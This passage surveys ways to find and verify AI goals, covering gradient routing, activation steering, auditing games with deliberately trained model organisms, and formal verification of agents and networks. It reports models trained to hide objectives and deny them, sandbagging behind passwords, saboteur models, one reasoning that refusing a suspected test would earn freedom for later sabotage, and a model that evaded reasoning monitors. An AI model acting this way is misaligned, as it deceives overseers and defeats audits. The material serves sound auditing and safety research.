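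The experiment is therefore a good reason to doubt that a goal detector trained on some networks will work on others. It doesn't show that researchers can't find a goal within one network by studying its activations, as Mini and colleagues partly did. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that their kind of classifier might have caused the failure. Sorting points into two groups is also a very simple task that requires no planning or adapting to obstacles.

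Rajcic and Søgaard's philosophical objections are harder to answer. A mouse might learn to find cheese while being aware only that it is looking for something yellow. A perfect reading of its brain would reveal "yellow", and researchers would need to know what is yellow in the mouse's surroundings to conclude that it seeks cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found that mice encode their progress through a task, and take this to mean that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. A network that worked this way could be goal-directed without having a part that holds the goal.

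### Training a network to keep its goals apart

If ordinary training spreads a goal across a network, designers can try to change the training. In 2024 Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which controls which weights learn from which examples. In a simple version, each training step changes the weights $\theta$ according to

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m(x) \odot \nabla L(x)$$

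Here $\nabla L(x)$ is the change that ordinary training on example $x$ calls for, $\eta$ is the step size, and $m(x)$ is a list of zeros and ones, where a zero stops a weight from learning from that example. Designers could let one group of the delivery robot's weights learn from delivery trips and another from charging trips, then switch off the charging group to see what the robot does without it. Cloud and colleagues used the method to remove abilities from language models by deleting a region chosen in advance. They also used it to separate the modules responsible for different behaviours in a reinforcement-learning agent. Selective Gradient Masking, a 2025 successor, confines a body of knowledge to weights that developers can then delete.

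This lets engineers switch a behaviour on or off, which is useful, but it doesn't let them write in a new goal. They also need to know which examples belong to which goal, though Cloud and colleagues report that labelling only some of the examples can be enough. In the original CoinRun training, however, no choice of labels could have separated running right from getting the coin. The designers would first have had to add levels with the coin elsewhere, and adding those levels improves the agent's goal even without routing.

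### Steering a finished model

Activation steering doesn't require retraining. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) explains a common version, in which researchers run a model on two contrasting sets of texts and record its activations at the last token of each. The steering vector is the difference between the averages:

$$v = \text{mean}(a \mid \text{set A}) - \text{mean}(a \mid \text{set B})$$

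The researchers then add $v$, usually scaled by some factor, to the activations while the model answers a new prompt. Such vectors can change whether a model refuses requests, what personality it shows and how factual its answers are, although it is unclear exactly why they work. For an LLM agent that delivers parcels, set A could contain instructions to go to room 14, and set B could contain the same instructions with room 12 instead.

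The resulting vector may only push the model towards a particular next action, rather than represent a goal. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared vectors from different sources, all applied in the same way, across three models and four kinds of task. The source made a large difference. The best vectors came from the moment when a model was about to produce or continue the desired behaviour, and having the behaviour somewhere in the source text was not enough. The researchers conclude that steering depends on what the model is about to do. This fits the GPT-OSS-20B results, where the next move became easier to read as the model got closer to making it.

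*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) notes that steering can also make a model's writing or reasoning worse, and that it depends on choosing a suitable layer and direction. One way to limit the damage is to steer only when necessary. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026), which looks for directions that correspond to the roles of LLM agents working in a team, describes earlier work in which a probe monitors whether a model is being truthful and adjusts the steering accordingly.

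Engineers could test whether a vector changes a delivery agent's goal by applying it and then blocking the usual route to room 14. An agent with the new goal should look for another way there, as the maze agent had to get around walls to reach an edited target. An agent that the vector merely pushes towards certain moves would probably get stuck. The engineers should also count how often the agent reaches room 14, not just how often it stays away from room 12, because an agent whose reasoning has got worse will miss both rooms.

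## Can auditors find a goal that was deliberately trained in?

Engineers who search a robot's network for a hidden goal and find nothing can't tell whether the goal is absent or their tools missed it. An auditing game avoids this problem. One team trains a model to have a goal that it won't admit to, and auditors who don't know the goal try to find it. The training team has to show that the model pursues the goal, so the game tests whether training can put a chosen goal into a network. It also tests the auditors' tools, because the training team can check their findings against the known goal. Researchers call these models model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

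### A model that plays to its scorer

The best-known game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Companies often train chatbots to get high scores from a reward model, which is a network trained to predict how much people will like an answer. If the reward model scores recipes too highly when they contain chocolate, the chatbot can raise its score by adding chocolate where it doesn't belong.

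Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated this with Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. They used three stages:

1. They trained the model on invented documents that describe 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that end with film recommendations.
2. They sampled several answers to each of many ordinary questions, scored the answers by how many biases they exploited, and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring answers.
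3. They had Claude, Anthropic's own model, try to extract confessions, and trained the Llama model to prefer answers that gave nothing away.

Hiding the goal also helps the model achieve it, because one of the biases described in the documents is that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training.

A model could do well in the second stage by learning a list of habits. To check for this, the researchers left five biases out of that stage, much as moving the coin in CoinRun separates two goals that training had rewarded equally. These five appeared only in the documents, yet the second stage made the model exploit them more often too. This is good evidence that it had learned something general, like "do whatever reward models favour". When the researchers instead trained the model to copy high-scoring answers, it did not generalise this way. The training method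 can therefore affect whether engineers get a goal or a set of habits.

The third stage worked well. Confessions fell almost to zero, even when Claude knew the secret. In one conversation, the model gave the efficiency of photosynthesis both as a percentage and as odds of 1:28. When a user asked about this, the version from before the third stage attributed the choice to a bias in its reward model, while the final version said it found the format helpful.

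*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that audited the original model found its objective. Marks and colleagues also got the original to reveal information about the biases by making it write something other than the assistant's answer. It did so in 1.2% of samples when it had to write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it had to continue a text about the assistant's behaviour. Neither method worked on the finished replica, even though it had the same goal, so a tool that exposes a goal in one model may miss it in another.

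Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues got better results with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was active both when the replica exploited various biases and when it processed the invented documents. But the researchers already knew the goal. In the original Llama model, the same feature is active mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so auditors who didn't know the goal might have overlooked it.

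### Agents as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore used an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. With chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, the agent found the original model's goal in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

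Pooling runs helps only if someone can recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones. If runs were independent, ten runs with a 13% chance of success each would include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to winning the game, and an outside auditor may have neither. Anthropic also used the same game to develop the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

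*AuditBench* is a broader test, with 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and a secret wish for users to become attached to the model. They trained each behaviour into some models with documents that describe it and into others with conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained each model not to confess, either by just showing it answers with the confessions removed or by also penalising the confessions.

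The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each investigation with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
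| Choosing the first words of an answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone. When the agent could have the model write users' messages, and had help choosing prompts for this, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. That led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and it found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the training method.

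The training method made as much difference as the tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had only had confessions removed from their training data. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool, text completion, reached 86.6% on the easier group. It makes a model continue raw text, and these models had learned their behaviour from raw text describing it. An unplanned goal would probably have no such description in the training data.

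Agents also neglected useful evidence. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never used it. For a model that cheated on impossible programming problems, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. They also followed false leads when honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have.

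Later work suggests that better tools help mainly with the easier models. *AuditBench*'s version of honesty steering did worse than no steering, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of 83% to 91% with an improved version, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. These figures cover only document-trained models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which compares a fine-tuned model with a reference model, also reports large gains on document-trained models and almost none on those trained on conversations. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested automated auditors on coding agents and found that the auditors' results can also depend on the background material they receive.

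Auditors may sometimes fail to find a behaviour because training instilled it only weakly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 *AuditBench* models before using them. Only seven showed their documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B without that training.

*AuditBench* is also a better test of finding behaviours than of finding goals. An auditor who reports that a model flatters people has described a habit but hasn't shown that the model would try another way to please them if flattery stopped working. The held-out biases in the earlier game came closer to testing for a goal.

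### Accusing the wrong model

Every *AuditBench* model has a hidden behaviour, and auditors aren't penalised for wrong guesses. Real auditors may also have to clear a model that has no hidden goal. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and partner organisations, describes a game that included such models and tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding one's abilities in a test. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had no such restriction, but the team could give them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

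The auditors had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three innocent ones, so they classified only one of the five models correctly. Calling every model innocent would have got three right. The probes detected deception in one sandbagging model, but the distracting habits also triggered them.

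In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and could train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore its full performance. But this sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Removing the hidden behaviour was easier than showing that it had been there, and removing it may be enough for a developer who only wants an accurate measure of what a model can do. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform in pursuit of a goal.

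Auditors did much better against models that made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two innocent versions. Two of the saboteurs were trained only on programming tasks, but their sabotage spread to questions about Anthropic's work, which they answered less well. A human auditor who read transcripts from an automated tester classified all five models correctly within two hours.

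The automated tester identified only one saboteur in its own reports. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but averaging the scores hid it. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, almost the same as if every transcript had scored 2. The innocent versions also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the averages even harder to tell apart. To catch rare behaviour, auditors should therefore read the worst transcripts as well as check the average score.

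### Planted goals and unplanned goals

An auditor's record on planted goals is useful only if it carries over to goals that nobody planted. One reason for doubt is that narrow training leaves traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 unrelated texts before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five positions $j$ in a text, they averaged the change in the network's activations:

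$$\bar\delta_j = \text{mean}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right)$$

They then translated this average into words. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", even though the average came from texts unrelated to baking. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, an agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying details.

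Mixing unrelated texts into the training data removed most of the trace, though some models then learned the planted material less well. The method also requires a copy of the model from before it acquired the goal. If a goal developed gradually throughout training, auditors might not know which earlier version to compare it with.

Crude training can also make a planted behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) using the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into the words they most favour. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Damage from training may therefore make a behaviour harder to detect with one tool but easy to detect with another.

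Wang and colleagues recommend blending the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

The planted behaviour has its full strength at $q = 1$ and is gone at $q = 0$. Engineers can look between these values for a model that still shows the behaviour but otherwise resembles the original. This makes the test fairer, but nobody knows how closely even a well-made model organism resembles a model that developed a hidden goal by accident.

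### Behaviour that waits for the right moment

A goal that affects behaviour only in rare circumstances is especially hard to find. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the classic demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a certain trigger appeared in the prompt and then to act harmfully. The behaviour could survive standard safety training, including training on prompts designed to provoke it. In some cases, training on such prompts taught models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safer than they were.

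Taylor and colleagues easily unlocked their sandbagging models, which seems to conflict with the result above. But their method worked only when the training example came from the test on which the model was underperforming. Auditors who don't know when a behaviour appears may not have the right example.

A model that can recognise a test doesn't need a planted trigger to hide its goal from auditors. One of the saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' game received an unauthorised request to release another AI model outside the company. In its private reasoning, it wrote that the request might be a test and that refusing could build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour. One open problem Treutlein and colleagues list is models that behave well whenever they suspect an audit. Their game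 didn't measure how reliably a model could do this.

### What written reasoning can show

In that case, the model's written reasoning revealed what its answer concealed, but a model can learn to act on a goal without writing it down. Treutlein and colleagues had a model plan each act of sabotage in writing, then deleted the plans and trained the saboteurs on the rest. The saboteurs still sometimes stated their intentions. When an auditing technique had one continue the words "The next time I'm deployed", it wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic. The researchers suspect that such admissions may be a side effect of the training method, so auditors shouldn't count on them in other models.

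Written reasoning also seems to be becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of secret codes in the reasoning, and in its other tests Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol. The results therefore show that Astra can hide things from monitors, but they don't show that it has a hidden goal. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

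Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a related worry about looped transformers. These networks run the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about later models, if other companies copy the design and take it further.

If a hidden goal appears in a model's reasoning, auditors still have a valuable lead, which they can follow up by changing the situation and watching what the model does. The absence of such a goal from the reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model has none, particularly if training has penalised confessions.

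### How much a failed search counts

Suppose engineers think there is a probability $p$ that a model has a hidden goal, and their audit would find such a goal with probability $d$. If the audit never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the probability that the model has a hidden goal is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 10%, a failed search lowers the probability to 1.5% when the detection rate $d$ is 86.6%, the best tool's rate on the easier *AuditBench* models. When $d$ is 22.2%, the average on the hardest models, the probability falls only to 8%. Repeating the audit helps if the runs fail for different reasons, but not if they all miss the goal because the model detects that it is being tested. A mathematical guarantee is attractive partly because engineers don't know $d$ for a goal that nobody planted, and because failed searches can't reduce the probability to zero unless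 $d$ is 1.

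## Can it be proved that a system pursues only its stated goal?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, has a precisely stated property. Unlike an audit, a proof would cover every situation that fits its assumptions, including those nobody thought to test. Engineers can prove the most about BDI agents, whose goals are entries in a list, less about trained networks, and the least about a whole robot in a real building.

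### Checking a BDI agent's decisions

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) verifies the part of a system that makes its high-level decisions, when programmers have written that part as a BDI agent. It uses model checking, in which a program tests whether a logical formula holds in every possible run of a system.

Their formulas can refer to time and to the agent's beliefs and intentions. The symbol $\Box$ means "at every moment from now on". $\mathbf{B}_r\,p$ means that robot $r$ believes $p$, and $\mathbf{I}_r\,p$ means that it has the goal $p$ and has selected a plan for it. This formula requires that the delivery robot never intends to use an exit that it believes is blocked:

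$$\Box(\mathbf{B}_r\,\text{blocked} \Rightarrow \neg\,\mathbf{I}_r\,\text{use\_exit})$$

To check it, engineers and the model checker go through these steps:

1. The engineers work out from the program which perceptions can reach the agent, such as "the exit is blocked" and "the parcel is on board".
2. Whenever the agent asks for new perceptions, the checker tries every combination. Two yes-or-no perceptions give four branches, and ten give 1,024.
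3. The checker runs the agent's program along each branch. It uses a special version of Java's virtual machine that can go back to an earlier point and try another branch.
4. It compares the agent's beliefs and intentions with the formula in every state it reaches. It doesn't need to explore the same state twice.
5. If a run breaks the formula, the checker reports that run. If it has explored all the states without finding one, it has proved the formula.

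The formula above could fail for a harmless reason. The robot may already intend to use the exit when its sensors report that the exit is blocked. A BDI program updates its beliefs before it drops hopeless intentions, so the robot would briefly believe the exit is blocked while still intending to use it. The checker could report this as a violation, and the programmers would have to decide whether to allow the brief overlap.

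Dennis and colleagues use a checker called AJPF. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that AJPF checks the code the agent will actually run, and does so in advance, so it doesn't slow the agent down. The checking itself takes a long time, and *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), which describes a rival method, calls AJPF "particularly slow".

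Dennis and colleagues tried the method on a simulated robot that searches a 3-by-3 grid for a person buried in rubble. They proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. They also proved that if it never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares. A second robot lifts the rubble. Once this robot believes a person is at a certain place, it will eventually either intend to free them or believe they are free. The researchers couldn't prove that it would ever believe the person was free, because its sensors might never report that the rubble was gone.

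These proofs don't establish that the robots' beliefs are true. Dennis and colleagues deliberately replace "nothing bad ever happens" with "the agent never believes that something bad happens". A delivery robot whose camera always shows an empty lobby could meet this requirement while running into people.

To prove something about the world outside the program, the researchers add assumptions as separate formulas. For the searching robot, they assume that it believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square, that it is always right about its own position, and that the person stays still. It follows that the robot will find the person. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the two might never be in the same square at the same time. These assumptions are strong, but they are written out, so anyone can challenge them.

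Engineers could use the same method to check the delivery robot for unwanted goals. A BDI program contains a limited number of goal labels, so they could try to prove that the robot never adopts any of the unwanted ones, such as "disable the off switch". A successful proof would apply to the robot's list of goals. It wouldn't show that the steps listed under "deliver to room 12" lead to room 12, though proving a further formula about the robot's actions might. It also wouldn't rule out the robot taking a bumpy shortcut that shakes a wire in the switch loose, unless the program had beliefs about the wire.

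### What verifiers prove about neural networks

A trained network has no list of beliefs and intentions for a formula to refer to, so verifiers work with its inputs and outputs. Engineers choose a region $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

or to find an input for which this is false.

For example, suppose a tiny network sets the delivery robot's speed $s$, in metres per second, from its distance $x$ to the nearest person, in metres:

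$$s(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 0.5)$$

The engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 0.8 when a person is within a metre. A simple verifier calculates the range of each term separately. The first term is at most 1 and the second at least 0, which shows only that the speed is at most 1. The verifier then splits the distances into three intervals. From 0 to 0.5, the speed is at most 0.5. From 0.5 to 0.75, it is at most 0.75. From 0.75 to 1, the second term is at least 0.25, so the speed is again at most 0.75. Together, these bounds prove the property for all of the infinitely many distances up to a metre.

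The best verifiers use more refined versions of these two steps, calculating bounds and splitting regions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the same maximum size as the year before. The Llama model used in several auditing games is about 500 times as large. Language models are also transformers, which are harder to verify. The competition's benchmark for transformers that classify images used networks with only 68,000 to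 76,000 parameters.

A network's size also doesn't show how much of its behaviour a proof covers. Some of the problems for the 138-million-parameter network allowed changes to only one pixel of an image. Another benchmark used image classifiers trained to be robust, one of which classified 85.4% of its test images correctly. For that classifier, Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60.3% of the images that the answer would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2/255. It ran out of time on another 14.3%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

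Verifiers can have bugs too. The competition's list of incorrect results and missing counterexamples has one entry for the winner and 94 for the tool in fourth place. The runner-up, which has none, was built largely by Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, over two months. The organisers hope that verifiers will eventually have to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

### Why "has this goal" is not yet such a property

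Verification could have shown that the CoinRun agent was not pursuing the coin. Engineers would have asked for a proof that the agent moves left whenever the coin is on its left and the way is clear, and a verifier might have found a counterexample. But the engineers would have had to define the set of all images that show a coin on the left, which is much harder than defining a range of pixel values.

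One benchmark in the competition has a partial solution. A network generates camera images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network and tries to prove that, throughout a range of inputs, the estimate is close to the distance given to the first network. The proof covers every image the first network produces from those inputs, but real camera images may differ.

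Goals are also about results that take many actions to achieve, so a proof has to include how the surroundings respond. A benchmark for drone controllers does this. The researchers train a function $V$ that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and the verifier tries to prove that

$$V(x_{t+1}) < V(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the drone's state at step $t$. If this holds throughout a suitable region around the target, the controller brings the drone back even after a gust of wind, provided that the gust doesn't push it out of the region.

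This is close to proving that the drone pursues a goal, since it tends to reach the target even when something disturbs it. However, the network in this benchmark has only 275 parameters, and the target is a set of coordinates. A goal such as "the parcel is in room 12, and nobody minds how it got there" is much harder to express in this form. The proof also models the drone's movements with a small network that the researchers trained to approximate the drone's physics, so the proof is about that approximation.

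The hardest part is proving that the system pursues no other goal. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so no proof can rule out every alternative. A proof about actions can't distinguish between two goals that require the same actions everywhere the proof covers. Engineers can still rule out a specific alternative they have thought of, such as running right wherever the coin is. Proving which goal a network represents internally would also require a precise definition of which activations count as a goal, and researchers don't agree on one.

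### Combining proofs about modules

Engineers can avoid verifying a whole robot at once by proving something about each module and then combining the results. Write $\langle A\rangle\,M\,\langle G\rangle$ for the claim that module $M$ guarantees $G$ whenever assumption $A$ holds. The basic assume-guarantee rule is

$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\,M_1\,\langle G\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}\rangle\,M_2\,\langle A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\,M_1 \parallel M_2\,\langle G\rangle}$$

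The two claims above the line are about separate modules, and the claim below it is about the two running together. For the delivery robot, $M_1$ could be the planner and $M_2$ the perception module. If the planner slows the robot down near every person that the perception module reports, and the perception module reports everyone within two metres, then the robot slows down near everyone within two metres.

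Dennis and colleagues reason in this way about their rescue robots. They prove that the searching robot sends a message when it believes it has found someone, and that the lifting robot eventually believes the person is free after receiving such a message. So if messages always arrive, whenever the searching robot believes it has found someone, the lifting robot will eventually believe that person is free. Checking the robots separately also takes much less work, because two robots with 1,000 possible states each have up to a million states together, but only 2,000 if engineers check one at a time.

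*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) applies modular verification to a robot in a nuclear waste store and checks the robot's BDI agent with AJPF. One condition in the agent's program is that the agent does not believe the radiation at its location is dangerous. If the radiation sensor fails, the agent may move into danger even though it is following its program correctly.

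Learned modules make such failures harder to rule out. Suppose tests show that the delivery robot's perception module detects 99.9% of people. The claim that it reports everyone is then false, so the rule doesn't apply, even though the proof about the planner is still correct. Nor does the test result establish that the robot will slow down 99.9% of the time, because the planner can change where the robot goes, and it may meet people in different places than it did in the tests.

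Suppose perception misses half the people on a shiny floor by the lift and nobody elsewhere. If 0.2% of the encounters in the tests happened there, the overall miss rate was 0.1%. But the area looks half as busy as it is, so the planner starts to send the robot there more often. If 10% of encounters now happen there, the robot misses 5% of people, although neither module has changed. This resembles the way planners exploit errors in learned world models. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, similarly concludes from a literature survey that accurate predictions alone don't show that a system with a world model is safe.

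Engineers can add a monitor for the doubtful assumption, such as a laser scanner that stops the robot if it detects something the camera missed. The proof then depends instead on the assumption that the camera and the scanner never miss the same person. That may be easier to support, unless the same conditions, such as a shiny floor, cause problems for both.

### The undecidability argument

Some researchers argue that proofs of this kind are impossible in general, whatever the size of the system. Their argument relies on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

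No program can read a robot's code and always determine correctly whether the robot will ever disable its off switch. For any program $P$, we can write code for a robot that makes deliveries, runs one more step of $P$ after each of them, and disables its switch if and only if $P$ finishes. A verifier that was always right about these robots could therefore be used to determine whether $P$ finishes, but no program can determine this for every $P$. Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

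Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept this argument but emphasise that it concerns arbitrary programs. Designers can start with components proved to have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, instead of building a robot whose behaviour depends on whether some unknown program finishes. Every system built this way has the property too, and there are infinitely many such systems.

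Their main example is halting. One layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation, so a network with any finite number of layers always finishes. Its input also has a fixed length of $L$ bits, so one could in principle check all $2^L$ inputs. This makes the question decidable, but checking every input is often infeasible. There are $2^{100}$ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, and checking a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Verifiers that check whole regions of inputs at once can be much faster, but only for some networks and properties.

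Melo and colleagues also propose a filter for systems that always halt. A judge function checks each output, and if the judge rejects one, the filter substitutes an output that the judge approves. The delivery robot's filter could replace a dangerous move with "stop". The filter guarantees that every final output satisfies the judge. But someone has to write the judge, which brings back the problem of specifying what people want. There must also be an acceptable substitute in every situation, and stopping isn't one if the robot is blocking a fire exit.

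Running a model in a loop can remove the guarantee that it halts, as when an LLM agent keeps requesting its next action. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. They add that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't ensure that the system is aligned.

Their reply refutes the claim that provably safe AI is impossible, but it doesn't provide a way to prove what goal a system has. Combining components preserves halting, but nobody has shown a general way to combine modules that preserves a property like "pursues only deliveries". For example, a predictor without goals can become part of an agent that has one. A proof also doesn't require halting, because a model checker can verify a program that runs forever if it has a manageable number of states. For an LLM agent with a step limit, the main obstacles are its size and the lack of a precise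 property to prove, while undecidability hardly matters.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, sets out a broader programme for building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee rests on three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines the conditions the system must meet, and a verifier shows that the system meets them according to the world model. For the delivery robot, the guarantee might be that the risk of a collision is at most 0.1% per trip.

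A robot that satisfies the specification may still have a hidden goal. The guarantee only limits the harm the robot can do in pursuing that goal. That may be enough for an office manager who cares about collisions, but it doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out, such as fire doors.

A world model for a whole building is the most obvious difficulty. Dennis and colleagues had argued against relying on such models over a decade earlier. They think an accurate model of an autonomous system and its surroundings needs many assumptions, some of which may be buried so deeply that even its builders miss them.

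*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has a partial answer. The model doesn't have to be complete, and where feasible it should allow for more than will really happen. For example, it could let people step out of any door at any time and walk at up to 2 metres per second. A proof would then cover everyone who stays within those limits, without predicting what any of them will do. But the robot would have to move very slowly past every door, and the guarantee still wouldn't cover anyone moving faster than the limit, such as someone on a scooter.

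Researchers have made some progress on the components, but learned world models remain a weak point. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents world models that are both learned and formally analysable as a vision for the next generation of agents. Its proposed agent would improve a predictive model through experience while building a simpler symbolic version for the verifier. As evidence that this is feasible, the paper cites research on learning world models with a measurable abstraction error (how far the simplified model departs from the original system).

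Suppose the verifier proves that the robot's collision risk is at most 0.1% per trip in the simplified model, and this figure can be wrong by at most 0.5 percentage points. The real risk is then at most 0.6%. But the engineers need a limit on the error for the trips the robot will actually make. If they measured the error on earlier trips, the limit may no longer hold once the planner changes its routes, as in the shiny floor example.

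### GRACE: what engineers can verify and what they can only monitor

GRACE, an architecture from Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, contributes to this programme by separating moral rules from the pursuit of goals. Its parts allow different kinds of assurance:

| Part | What it does | Possible assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Moral module | Works out which types of action are permissible | Formal verification, because it uses explicit logic |
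| Decision module | Chooses a specific action to achieve the goal | Usually no firm guarantee, because it may be a trained network |
| Guard | Blocks actions that don't belong to a permissible type | Monitoring, which is exact in some cases and probabilistic in others |

The moral module applies rules with priorities, and a human adviser can correct it. In the main example, an AI therapist has a rule to protect private data. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The module classifies the patient's location as private, so the therapist does nothing. The adviser objects that the therapist should have reported the danger, and the module adds a rule to report foreseeable harm, which takes priority over privacy.

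Because these rules are explicit, engineers could check what follows from them in every case the rules can describe. This wouldn't show that the rules are good, or that the system had correctly recognised a threat of self-harm, since that may depend on a neural network that interprets the patient's message.

The moral module can also reason correctly and still leave an important choice to the decision module. In a later version of the example, the patient also asks the therapist not to intervene. The system has a rule to follow patients' wishes, but nobody has ranked it against the rule to report harm. The moral module therefore permits either action, and the decision module chooses. Engineers could verify the moral module completely and still not know whether the therapist would call for help.

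The guard then checks the chosen action. If the therapist has decided to report the danger and tries to phone a number that isn't an emergency number, the guard can block the call. That check is easy, but it is harder to tell whether a whole conversation will count as respecting the patient's wishes, because that depends on what happens next. Jahn and colleagues accept that such checks may be "probabilistic at best". They have built two proof-of-concept versions, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and are working on a full implementation, which they plan to evaluate for reliability and loss of performance.

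In the delivery robot, this kind of guard could reliably block an explicit command to disable the off switch. To block the bumpy shortcut for the same reason, it would have to predict that the bumps will shake the wire loose. If its model of the robot doesn't include the wire, it will let the robot take the shortcut.
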